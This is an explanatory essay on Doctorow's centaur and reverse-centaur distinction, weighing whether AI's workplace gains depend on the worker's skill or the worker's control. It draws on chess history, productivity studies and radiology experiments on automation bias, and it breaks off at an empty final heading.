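# Centaurs and reverse centaurs: Cory Doctorow's distinction, and whether AI's gains go mainly to skilled users

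## What does Doctorow mean by a centaur and a reverse centaur?

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and journalist who writes about technology and the companies that sell it, calls a worker a centaur when a machine assists them on terms they set. A reverse centaur is a worker conscripted to assist a machine, at the machine's pace and on someone else's terms. The centaur of Greek myth has a human head and torso on a horse's body, so the human part steers and the horse part supplies the strength. In a reverse centaur, the machine steers and the person supplies the strength. Doctorow uses the distinction to explain why some people praise AI at work while others hate it.

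His fullest account is a book of June 2026, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, whose introduction the publisher, Macmillan, has put online. He argues there that AI is good or bad for a worker depending on whether the worker chooses when and how to use it. This is a claim about control, but people who retell it often turn it into a claim about skill, that AI mainly benefits those who already have the expertise to judge its output. Either claim could be true without the other, since an employer can force a tool on an expert and a beginner can choose to use one.

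### Two freelance writers

The book opens with Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago. In May 2025 American newspapers carried a summer reading list under his name, and a chatbot had made up ten of its fifteen books. Buscaglia admitted this to Jason Koebler, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, said that he normally checked such material but had not this time, and took all the blame.

Koebler found that the list was one item in a 64-page "Best of Summer" supplement from King Features Syndicate, a division of the publisher Hearst, and that Buscaglia had produced most of the lists in it. (The hammock guide quoted a professor of leisure studies who does not exist either.) Koebler had worked on similar lists as an intern at *Washington Monthly*, where three interns shared the job, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that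 no single writer could have done all this unaided, that whoever assigned it was in effect ordering chatbot copy, and that Buscaglia's real job was to take the blame for the chatbot's errors. In an earlier account, *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) called someone in that position an "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for a person or arrangement that absorbs the blame for decisions made elsewhere.

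This is an inference from the size of the job. Doctorow concedes in the 2025 version that nobody has established that an editor told Buscaglia to use a chatbot, and Buscaglia blamed only himself.

The other freelancer is Doctorow. He wanted to quote something he had heard on a podcast but couldn't remember the speaker or the show. He installed Whisper, OpenAI's open-source speech-to-text model, on his laptop, gave it thirty or forty hours of podcasts he had recently heard, and kept working while it transcribed them. A couple of hours later, he searched the transcripts for phrases he remembered and found the passage in minutes. The transcripts had time codes, so he could open the recording at the right spot and correct the quotation against the audio.

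Doctorow attributes his delight and Buscaglia's humiliation to how much choice each had. Doctorow decided to use Whisper and could have dropped it at any moment, while Buscaglia's workload left him no other way to finish. Doctorow rejects the more obvious explanation, that he used AI to transcribe while Buscaglia used it to write. He knows writers who use chatbots to test ideas or suggest improvements, and he likes their work. He also points out that artists were using chance to generate text long before computers did. The Dadaists, for example, cut up manuscripts and rearranged the pieces.

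The two anecdotes illustrate the distinction well but are a poor test of it, because they differ in the task, the deadline and the effort of checking as well as in who set the terms. Doctorow had one quotation to verify, and a time code led straight to it. Buscaglia had a whole supplement, which he could check only by looking up every book and every professor.

### The definitions at work

Doctorow broadly defines a centaur as anyone who gets help from a machine. The book's introduction lists ordinary cases: riding a bicycle, driving a car, wearing a hearing aid, multiplying large numbers on a calculator, and muting the television when an advertisement comes on. By that definition, nearly everyone is a centaur several times a day. The contrast with the reverse centaur, who is "conscripted" to help a machine, narrows the definition. His comic example is the *I Love Lucy* episode in which Lucy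 and Ethel wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The belt can move chocolates but cannot wrap them, so the women have to wrap them at its speed.

His serious examples come from Amazon. By his account, AI-equipped cameras time the movements of warehouse workers and log their "time off-task", and workers who miss a quota face penalties. Delivery drivers sign in to at least nine apps, and software scores their driving all day. They lose points for braking or swerving, even to avoid a hazard, and for leaving the prescribed route, even when it is blocked. Doctorow argues that the driver is there only because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door.

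Doctorow compares this with his own car, which warns him when he drifts out of his lane and once braked by itself when the driver ahead stopped short. He was startled and grateful. Both vehicles carry software that monitors driving, but they differ in what happens to the driver as a result.

Doctorow's test, drawn from the warehouse, is whether the worker gets to choose "where, when, and how" to use the automation. A picker might well want smart glasses that highlight the right item in a crowded bin, and Doctorow has nothing against forklifts. The test concerns the terms of the work, not its quality, so a centaur can still do bad work. Doctorow writes that a cyclist who commutes by choice may ride recklessly and crash, but is still in a different position from a delivery rider with an impossible quota and shrinking pay. He also acknowledges that his own position is comfortable. He works for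 himself, nobody expects more pages from him when he gets a new tool, and when a former student's AI writing aid bored him after ten minutes, he stopped using it.

### Where the words come from

In *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the use of "centaur" for a union of person and machine to 1929, when the novelist Booth Tarkington applied it to the racing driver and the stunt pilot. The sense Doctorow adopted comes from chess.

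Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and the next year he tried playing with a computer instead of against one. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes the match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had a PC running the chess software of his choice, which guarded him against tactical blunders and left him free to plan. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers on both sides they drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games prove little, but this is an early example of skill compression, a narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger performers when both use the machine. (Skill amplification is the opposite, a widening of the gap.)

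In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Human-computer teams outplayed even Hydra, a chess supercomputer. Grandmasters entered with several machines each, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, running three ordinary computers at once. Kasparov credited their process, saying their skill at directing the machines outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess. By his account they were amateurs at chess but highly skilled at coaching chess programs, so whether they count as novices depends on which skill one means. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

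Kasparov called the format "Advanced Chess". The word "centaur" appears nowhere in his essay, though writers often credit him with it. O'Toole found it in a December 2001 exchange on an internet newsgroup for computer chess, where one poster had to explain to another what "Centaur/Advanced chess" meant. By February 2003 the software firm ChessBase had a "Centaur Room" on its website for people who wanted to play as partners with their computers.

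"Reverse centaur" is much younger. Its earliest known use is in Doctorow's *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI*, a post on his blog, Pluralistic, from 17 February 2021, commenting on a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor about warehouse robots. Robots are good at hauling loads over long distances but bad at picking, which means grasping one odd-shaped item after another, so people pick the items that robots bring them. A picker who walks the aisles handles roughly 100 items an hour, compared with more than 300 in the automated system. Workers no longer have to walk, but the robots set the pace for hours of standing, bending and reaching. Doctorow cited reporting that injury rates at Amazon's warehouses had climbed in step with automation.

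In that post a centaur was still a system in which human and machine together "do more than either one could do on their own". Some academic work uses the same test, such as *The Digital Centaur as a Type of Technologically Augmented Human*, which defines its subject as a person who solves problems better with AI than either would alone. But the picker at 300 items an hour also passes that test, and Doctorow considers that picker a standard reverse centaur. In the post he already saw the problem as one of power, and he named unionisation as the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. The later definitions are based on power and drop the requirement of superior output.

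Doctorow also changed what "reverse centaur" refers to. In 2021 it was a system. In a September 2025 column about the idea for the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, he summarised it as a machine that uses a human being as its assistant. In his 2026 book, the term refers to the human being.

Doctorow has also changed his account of where the terms originated. In 2021 he credited "automation theorists" with only "centaur" and offered "reverse centaur" as its "dark corollary". In 2023, in a passage that Observational Epidemiology's *The term of the day is "Reverse Centaur"* (2023) quotes, he placed "centaur" in "AI circles". The 2025 summary attributes both terms to "automation theory". The book also attributes "centaur" to automation theory, then defines "reverse centaur" without giving it a separate origin.

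Doctorow credits automation researchers with the term "reverse centaur", but unless someone finds an older example, he most likely coined it himself. The academic example in the Dialect Society thread dates from September 2021, seven months after his post. It comes from a paper on economic planning by a data scientist at the University of Essex, Samothrakis (2021), *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*. Samothrakis warns of low-wage economies in which humans help machines, and cites the same O'Connor column. The May 2020 preprint, Samothrakis (2020), *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, has the surrounding passage on wages and shoe factories but doesn't mention centaurs. Samothrakis may well have found the phrase on Doctorow's blog, though nothing proves it.

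The idea of a reverse centaur is older than the phrase. In 1969 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter imagined "a cybernetic Centaur or even Minotaur", and the Minotaur, with a bull's head on a man's body, is a centaur reversed. But Walter was thinking of electrodes in the brain, not jobs.

Management researchers use "centaur" in yet another way. In terminology from a 2023 experiment with consultants, a centaur is a worker who divides a job into subtasks, gives some to the AI and does the rest. The definition applies whether or not anyone forced the worker to use AI.

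### What "AI" covers, and how studies measure its effects

Doctorow calls "AI" an "incoherent grab bag" of technologies, and his own examples support this. The software that watches Amazon's pickers and drivers is algorithmic management, which means software that assigns, times, scores or disciplines workers. Whisper transcribes speech. Buscaglia's chatbot is generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to an instruction. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next. Such a model can attach an invented title to a real novelist because the combination is plausible, which is how a reading list can end up with ten books that don't exist. AI agents use these models to carry out tasks of many steps, for example by searching, running code and editing files, with little human direction. Their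 users typically receive a finished piece of work and have to judge it all at once.

Most research on who gains from AI at work concerns generative AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research by type of study. Controlled trials randomly assign people to do a set task with or without the tool, and field experiments do the same in real workplaces. Natural experiments use accidents of timing, such as a tool reaching some teams before others. Digital-trace studies use records from freelance platforms and software projects. Productivity gains are about 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally lower in natural experiments.

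The kind of task matters too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rate each task on how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another and how much context it needs. They count a task as complex if it is demanding on at least three of the four. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so there is least evidence about the complex work that experienced professionals spend much of their day on.

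Output is easier to measure than skill. Researchers time the work, count finished units such as resolved customer queries, or have graders score quality without knowing who used AI. To measure skill, some studies use tenure, some use performance before the tool was introduced, and some use job grade. These measures can disagree, since a person can spend ten years in a post and remain mediocre at it. Sorting workers by last month's results also puts some good workers who had a bad month among the weak, and those workers will tend to improve the next month with or without AI. Separating the tool's effect from that rebound requires a comparison with equally low-scoring workers who lacked the tool.

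Who gains most can also depend on whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. Suppose a novice goes from two reports a day to three, and an expert from six to seven. Each has gained one report, but that is a 50% gain for the novice and about 17% for the expert. A study that reports percentages will therefore describe skill compression, although the gap between them is still four reports.

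None of these measures records whether the worker wanted the tool. A trial that randomly assigns access measures the effect of access. To measure the effect of choice as well, researchers have to let some workers decide when to use the AI and require others to use it throughout.

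## Is the distinction about skill or about control?

Doctorow has explained many times who counts as a centaur, and his explanations don't all cover the same people. In most of them, a centaur is whoever sets the terms of the work. In August 2026 he added that centaurs are experienced.

Doctorow put the control claim most plainly in his May 2025 Pluralistic post, *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers*. He argued that programmers give such different accounts of AI because their circumstances differ. Workers "with power and control" become centaurs and use AI to improve their working lives, while workers who are losing power have it used on them as an "electronic whip". The happy programmers he had heard from worked on their own projects, where the tools did small chores and left them the hard problems. He thought such excitement might well be justified, to the extent that the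 workers had power over their bosses and their conditions.

In the book, Doctorow still bases the distinction on control, with the test of "where, when, and how". In a passage that the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) quotes in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow adds that the power relationships among the people using a device matter more than its technical characteristics.

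### The passage about discernment

The skill claim rests mainly on one passage in *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 1 August 2026). The article discusses an essay by Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant who had spent a year and a half asking executives and their staff what AI was doing for their businesses. Suresh said he had not seen a single successful corporate AI project. That is one consultant's experience, and the field experiments described above did find gains. Doctorow wanted to reconcile Suresh's account with skilled technologists' insistence that AI helps them do great work.

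In the version that the news site the Nerve republished three days later as *The people who tell you 'AI is changing everything' are lying*, Doctorow answered that these people are centaurs, "experienced workers" who get help from automation "on terms that they set for themselves". He says their skill and experience give them the discernment to recognise good code and, more important to him, to judge when a code-generation tool is worth using at all.

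Doctorow makes both claims in one sentence, but skill can't explain why some people in that essay are happy with AI and others aren't. He set out to explain how skilled technologists felt about AI, and the unhappy people in the essay are skilled too. Suresh described business leaders who confidently order their professionals to use AI, even when the professionals don't think it will help. When Doctorow lists what the delighted coders don't have to put up with, every item concerns control. Nobody ranks them on a scoreboard of how much AI they use, rejects a project as not "sufficiently AI", or makes them prove that AI couldn't have done the job.

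In Doctorow's essay, skill explains the quality of the work, not whether someone is a centaur or a reverse centaur. He expects a tool that needs constant supervision by experienced people to improve what they make at a higher cost, not to let an employer fire 99 of 100 programmers and give their work to the one who remains. Skilled programmers also need control to use their judgment, since recognizing that the tool is wrong for a job helps little if the boss insists on it anyway.

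### Skilled or not, in control or not

A month earlier, in Pluralistic's *The difference between "today's task" and "accretive work"*, Doctorow recalled the puzzle that started him writing about reverse centaurs and AI. Experienced programmers whose judgement he trusted told him AI was letting them write the best code of their lives. Others, just as experienced and reliable, described a nightmare. One of them worked in aviation and thought nobody should ever fly again, because of the code they'd had to sign off on. If both groups are equally experienced, experience can't explain the difference. Doctorow's explanation is that the happy programmers, unlike the others, got to "decide and direct" their use of the tools.

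In the same post he welcomed people with no programming expertise. He knows plenty of them who have got real value from vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and running what it writes. He sees them as successors to the amateurs who used Visual Basic or HyperCard, a 1980s Apple program for building simple software, to make their own tools without paying a programmer to interpret their needs.

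His examples therefore fill all four combinations of skill and control:

| | The worker sets the terms | Someone else sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled** | Experienced programmers who say AI lets them write the best code of their lives | An equally experienced aviation programmer who had to sign off on code they considered unsafe |
| **Not skilled** | Technical novices who use AI to write small programs for themselves | Orphans whom factory owners put to work on textile machines in the Industrial Revolution |

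The orphans come from the May 2025 post and did not use AI. Doctorow's point was that the new machines were easy enough for a child to run, so factory owners could replace weavers who had apprenticed for seven years. Amazon's warehouse pickers would be a modern example in the same cell, if picking counts as unskilled.

The novices are hard to reconcile with the August passage, where a centaur has experience. Doctorow deals with this by separating software people write for themselves from "production code", which other people have to use, maintain and improve. He takes this from an essay by the software engineer Kellan Elliott-McCrea, who contrasts "I got it working" with something the future can build on. Someone who vibe-codes a recipe sorter can tell whether it sorts recipes, and if it breaks, nobody else suffers. That kind of checking is not nearly enough for code in an aircraft. How much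 discernment a person needs depends on who else relies on the result, and that is separate from both control and the person's general level of skill.

Skilled workers also tend to have more control, because skill is one of the things that gives workers control. Doctorow himself argues in the Amazon post that weavers' long training gave their guilds the power to regulate the quality of cloth, and that tech companies pampered their programmers because programmers were scarce and the companies feared losing them. This makes the two claims harder to test separately. If a survey finds that senior staff like AI more than junior staff do, the reason could be that senior staff are better at judging its output or that their managers leave them alone.

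### People who read it as a claim about skill

Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches at the University of Massachusetts, explains AI's benefits almost entirely by the user's skill. In his magazine column, as summarised by the university in *Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect Magazine*, he argues that AI may lift experts further but is more likely to hinder novices who are learning a subject. His evidence includes an expert-level student who uses an AI assistant and reliably gets through "20 times more" work than Zuckerman does. He also cites Kasparov, but the freestyle chess tournament Kasparov described was won by two amateurs, which fits poorly with this view.

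Other readers have taken Doctorow to be making a claim about skill. Joshua Pauling, reviewing the book in Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), sees promise in transcription, translation and database searches when the people doing them have enough knowledge and experience to notice mistakes, and says these are what Doctorow calls centaur uses. But he also quotes Doctorow's hope for arrangements that "let some of us choose to be centaurs", which doesn't make skill a requirement. Pauling wanted Doctorow to explain more of his reasoning and couldn't find a consistent framework beneath the stories, which is a fair complaint on this point. The West Coast Stat Views post *Cory Doctorow on why centaurs like AI* introduces the discernment passage with the remark that language models are useful if you understand them and know the job that needs doing. That is sensible advice,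 but an Amazon programmer who followed it would still have to meet the quota.

Most reviewers have taken the book as an argument about power. Lance Eaton (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI by Cory Doctorow*, describes the difference as one between choosing a tool and being forced to serve as its human assistant. The security specialist Daniel Miessler calls the analogy "phenomenal" in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, even though he thinks Doctorow is wrong about what AI is and where it is heading.

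### Is it only "I chose it" against "my boss chose it"?

Doctorow's test is closer to whether workers can decide when to use a tool than to who picked it. If a newspaper buys transcription software and its reporters use it when they like, they are centaurs even though the boss chose the tool. Suppose instead that a freelance translator chooses to use a chatbot, and her clients respond by halving her deadlines until she can't work without it. She has become a reverse centaur, though she chose the tool and uses it the same way as before. A sceptic might still say that Doctorow is really objecting to having a boss, and he probably wouldn't mind the charge much, given what he writes about power relationships.

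If the control claim is right, the same software on the same task can be good for one worker and bad for another who is equally skilled. A list of which tasks suit AI would then leave out control, which matters most to the people doing the work.

The idea is still loose because it combines two conditions. A reverse centaur is conscripted, and also does the assisting. Someone might freely take a well-paid job checking an AI's output, with plenty of time for each item, and so meet only the second condition. Neely (2026), in *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)*, a consultant's note on an interview with the historian Ada Palmer, defines a reverse centaur by role alone, as the person who checks the machine's output, corrects its errors and runs its errands. Neely says that many companies promise their staff the centaur arrangement but build the reverse. By this definition the willing checker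 is a reverse centaur, but under Doctorow's test they are not, because nobody conscripted them.

### Control in degrees

Most workers have some control over their tools, but not complete control. Doctorow, relying on reporting by Noam Scheiber of the *New York Times*, says Amazon's managers raised programmers' quotas to a level nobody could reach without AI, though they never ordered anyone to use it. (Amazon says it treats AI as an assistant for its programmers.) Doctorow sees the same pressure in Buscaglia's summer supplement.

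Some of the workers Suresh met were under pressure to use AI and didn't. They did the job as they had for decades and said that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had done it. Others set chatbots to prompt one another in circles, just to use enough computation to place well on the company's leaderboard. These workers quietly took back the decision about whether to use AI in their work, though doing so wasted effort and involved some dishonesty.

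Control includes deciding whether to use the tool, for which tasks, at what speed, with how much time to check, and who answers for the mistakes. An Amazon programmer may keep the formal right to refuse the tool but lose control over the speed of the work. A self-employed writer might decide everything except what clients will pay. Eaton describes a softer pressure on consumers, who use self-checkout or order online because businesses have made it the cheap and quick way, and are then told it was their own choice. Eaton also points out that the Writers Guild, which Doctorow offers as a model of resistance, has far more leverage than most people in this position.

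The distinction is still useful, just as it is still useful to call jobs secure or precarious even though many fall somewhere in between. But whether a company required AI is a poor measure of who is a reverse centaur. Researchers would learn more by asking whether workers could stop using the tool for a week without a penalty.

### Reading the label off the outcome

The charge that the distinction is circular is more serious. In the passage Solove quotes, Doctorow writes that when some people swear a tool is worse than useless and others swear by it, "you can bet" that the critics are reverse centaurs and the fans are centaurs. Doctorow infers the label from how people feel about the tool. If that were the only way to assign it, "centaurs like AI" would be true by definition, and no survey could contradict it.

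Some descriptions make benefiting from technology part of what it means to be a centaur. The book-preview site NetGalley defines a centaur as someone who can use technology to become a better, "more productive version of themself", and Miessler's paraphrase of the idea includes "you benefit from automation". Under either definition, a centaur cannot lose by using AI. The Portobello Bookshop's description of the British edition of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* says a centaur "chooses" to use technology for the things that matter to them, which allows for a centaur who chooses badly.

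Doctorow defines centaurs and reverse centaurs by the terms of their work, such as quotas, contracts, penalties and settings the worker can or can't change. An outsider can establish these without asking whether the person is happy. His evidence is weaker, because he heard from delighted programmers and despairing ones and classified them afterwards. For the aviation programmer he has at least one independent fact, the duty to sign off on the code, but for the happy programmers he has mostly their happiness to go on.

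If the label "centaur" doesn't depend on the outcome, a centaur can still be harmed by using AI. *Why I Don't Believe In Centaurs* (Leslie, 2026) describes a possible example from the autumn of 2026. As Leslie tells it, Santiago Schnell, a mathematician and provost of Dartmouth College, had to resign over his use of AI after students ran his writing through detection software, which rated all nine of his articles that year as overwhelmingly AI-written. Few employees have more say than a provost over how they write an opinion column. If Schnell was a centaur, neither that choice nor his expertise protected him. He looks like Doctorow's reckless cyclist, who is free and crashes anyway. One case proves little, but it does rule out the strongest form of the control claim, that choice alone makes AI good for a worker.

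### The people who stopped

A tool's users may also seem satisfied because the dissatisfied ones have stopped using it. Doctorow gave up on his former student's writing aid after ten minutes, so a survey of its users would have missed him. Workers who have to use a tool can't drop out of the sample this way.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Two firms have a hundred workers each, and a tool suits forty of them at each firm. At the firm where use is optional, the other sixty try the tool and stop, so a survey of current users finds that all of them like it. At the firm where use is compulsory, the survey finds that only 40% of users like it. The results differ even though choice has not made the tool work better for anyone.

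Doctorow can reply that choice helped by letting sixty people at the optional firm drop a tool that was no good to them, while sixty at the other firm are stuck with it. That benefit supports the control claim as far as workers' welfare goes, but not the further idea that people get better results from AI because they chose it. To test that idea, researchers would have to include everyone who was offered the tool, even those who dropped it.

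Contentment is also a weak guide because people who can't judge quality may be happy with bad output, which bears on the skill claim. In the Amazon post, Doctorow says users of the language-learning app Duolingo can't spot errors in its AI-written lessons, because anyone who could wouldn't need the lessons. In an opinion poll, a beginner who freely chose such a course and loved it would count as a success for centaurs, but might be learning mistakes.

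### What would count against each claim

The skill and control explanations both predict that AI will benefit skilled workers who decide how they use it and harm unskilled workers who don't. To tell the explanations apart, we need evidence about skilled workers who lack that control and unskilled workers who have it.

If the control claim is right, experts whose employers impose AI should fare worse than equally skilled experts who decide for themselves, and novices who choose it for their own purposes should do better than they would have without it. Faring worse here means more strain, more blame, lower pay or a worse working day. Output alone can't refute the claim, since Doctorow's model of a reverse centaur is a warehouse picker who handles three times as many items as before. Evidence that compulsory users did as well as voluntary users on those measures, with those who quit included,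 would weaken the claim. So would evidence that people with plenty of control regularly harmed themselves with AI, as Schnell did, or slowly lost skills without noticing.

The skill claim has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version, which is closest to what Doctorow wrote in August, is that people need discernment to do good work with AI when others depend on the result. It would be false if novices who couldn't check the output did such work as well as experts who could. The ambitious version is Zuckerman's, that experts gain and novices mostly don't. If that is true, gains under equal terms should rise with skill, most steeply where errors are hard to see. Skill compression is direct evidence against it. A defender could say that compression happens only where the AI is reliable or someone has already checked its answers, but would need to name those jobs before seeing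 the results.

The economist David Autor takes a position between these. He argues that AI could let more workers with "complementary knowledge" make decisions now reserved for elite experts, including some of the work of doctors, lawyers and software engineers. The largest gains could then go to people with some expertise, who know enough to use AI's help but still need it. Autor presents this as a possibility, not a forecast, but a trial could still provide evidence against it. If nurses using an AI did no better at a doctor's tasks than people with no medical training using the same AI, the nurses' knowledge would not be complementing the AI.

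## Can people catch an AI's mistakes, and does expertise help?

The claim that AI's gains go mainly to skilled users depends on experienced people noticing when an AI is wrong. They notice more often than beginners, but not reliably. In the experiment that measured this most directly, very experienced radiologists reached the right answer in 45.5% of the cases where an AI had suggested a wrong one, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. When other researchers gave radiologists a real AI, which made both good and bad predictions, years of experience did not predict who would benefit.

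In August 2026 Doctorow wrote that experienced programmers can recognise good code, but two years earlier he had argued that almost nobody can keep catching an AI's errors once that becomes their job.

### Why the mistakes are hard to see

He made that argument in two April 2024 posts on Pluralistic, *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* and *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed*. He was criticizing a standard answer to worries about AI errors, which is to keep a "human in the loop" who checks the machine's output before anyone relies on it.

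A language model predicts likely text, so its mistakes tend to look plausible. Doctorow's example is a software library, a package of ready-made code that programmers import by name. AI coding tools kept importing one called "huggingface-cli", which didn't exist. The real library's developers had given it a slightly different name that broke the usual convention, and the tools used the name that would have followed it. A security researcher noticed this and published a harmless package under the invented name. Numerous companies built it into their software, so a criminal could have used the same method to spread malicious code.

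In a 2025 post about Amazon's programmers on his blog, Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow gives an example of an AI mistake that is hard to catch. A family of libraries might include "text.parsing.docx" and "text.parsing.xml", while the plain-text one is named "text.txt.parsing". If an AI guesses "text.parsing.txt", a reviewer will probably miss the mistake, because they would have guessed the same name. Doctorow argues that a junior programmer's mistakes are easier to find because they tend to break a pattern.

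Doctorow also argues that an employer saves money only if each reviewer gets through a lot of AI output, so the machine sets the pace. Reviewing code is already harder than writing it, he argues, and harder still when the code is usually fine, because the reviewer has to watch for rare errors that could come at any moment. He compares the job to a driving instructor's, which he considers much harder than driving. He also mentions airport screeners, who are good at spotting shampoo bottles but, he says, miss nearly every gun and bomb that testers smuggle past them. In a 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Doctorow predicted that a job of reviewing every decision and approving the correct ones would turn into "just press the green button".

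Doctorow goes too far when he says the errors are by definition almost unnoticeable. An error can be statistically likely and still look wrong to someone who knows the exception. For example, a programmer who uses the real library every week may well know its odd name. The point about vigilance is harder to reconcile with the claim that skill helps, because experts get bored and tired too.

### An older warning

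Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing earlier vigilance research, she noted that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if the designers chose a computer because it decides faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

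Operators also lose skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. Even someone who examines a case closely can defer to the machine in this way. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It raises the possibility that chatbots make the bias worse, because fluent, assured prose can make an answer seem more certain than it is, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

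### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing and categorising breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

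A later and smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings were false alarms that pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. The table shows how each group did.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI finding |
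|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, experience mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. With correct suggestions, the inexperienced mammogram readers were within three points of the veterans. With wrong ones, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but still less than half the time. Wrong suggestions didn't sway the very experienced aneurysm readers at all.

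The groups were small. Only five of the 27 mammogram readers were in the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The brain-scan percentages are based on thirty ratings per group. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the same readers would have done on those twelve images without one.

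How much experience is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the experiment's error rate of 12 in 40, the mammogram figures work out to an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced. If the AI were wrong only once in twenty times and everyone responded to it in the same way, that gap of nearly ten points would shrink to about four. (People may not respond in the same way, since those who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one.)

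Dratsch told RSNA that feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias. But accountability makes people check more carefully only if they have time.

### A strong AI that didn't help on average

Dratsch and colleagues chose the AI's errors themselves and set a high error rate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested a real AI in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published as a working paper in 2023). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Alongside the X-rays, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers compared each reading with the pooled opinion of five senior chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

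The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that gives the probability of each condition. Agarwal and colleagues scored it on how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88, so working together could have improved on the AI alone.

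Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate, though it moved their estimates toward the AI's, cutting the average difference by 18%. Seeing the clinical history made them slightly more accurate. The AI's predictions had no average benefit because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They helped when they put a condition's probability near zero or when the radiologist was unsure. They reduced accuracy when they put the probability in the middle range, or when the radiologist was already confident without the AI that the condition was absent.

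Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. In simplified form, their model is:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

The odds are the radiologist's odds that the patient has the condition. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent, given what the radiologist already knows. For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, meaning too much weight on the AI relative to one's own information, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. On average, their radiologists showed automation neglect.

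The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray. Neglect, or giving the AI too little weight, would only have made it less useful. In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, which is odds of 1.5. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would triple the odds. But the prediction is mostly based on that same shadow, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.2, for a probability of 64%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) but ignores the overlap multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and ends up at 72%, which is too high even though they underweighted the AI.

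This counts against some popular remedies. Dratsch suggested showing users the AI's confidence and teaching them how it works. Agarwal and colleagues did both. They gave radiologists the AI's probabilities, an account of how well it performed and fifty worked examples, but its uncertain predictions still made their decisions worse. Offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus tied to accuracy did not significantly change the results.

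Doctorow would prefer that radiologists read the X-ray first and look again if the AI disagrees. In one version of the experiment, 35 radiologists worked much like this, reading every case alone and then again with the AI's prediction. A second look can catch a missed diagnosis, but the losses among confident readers suggest it can also lead a radiologist to abandon a right answer.

### Experience, accuracy and knowing one's limits

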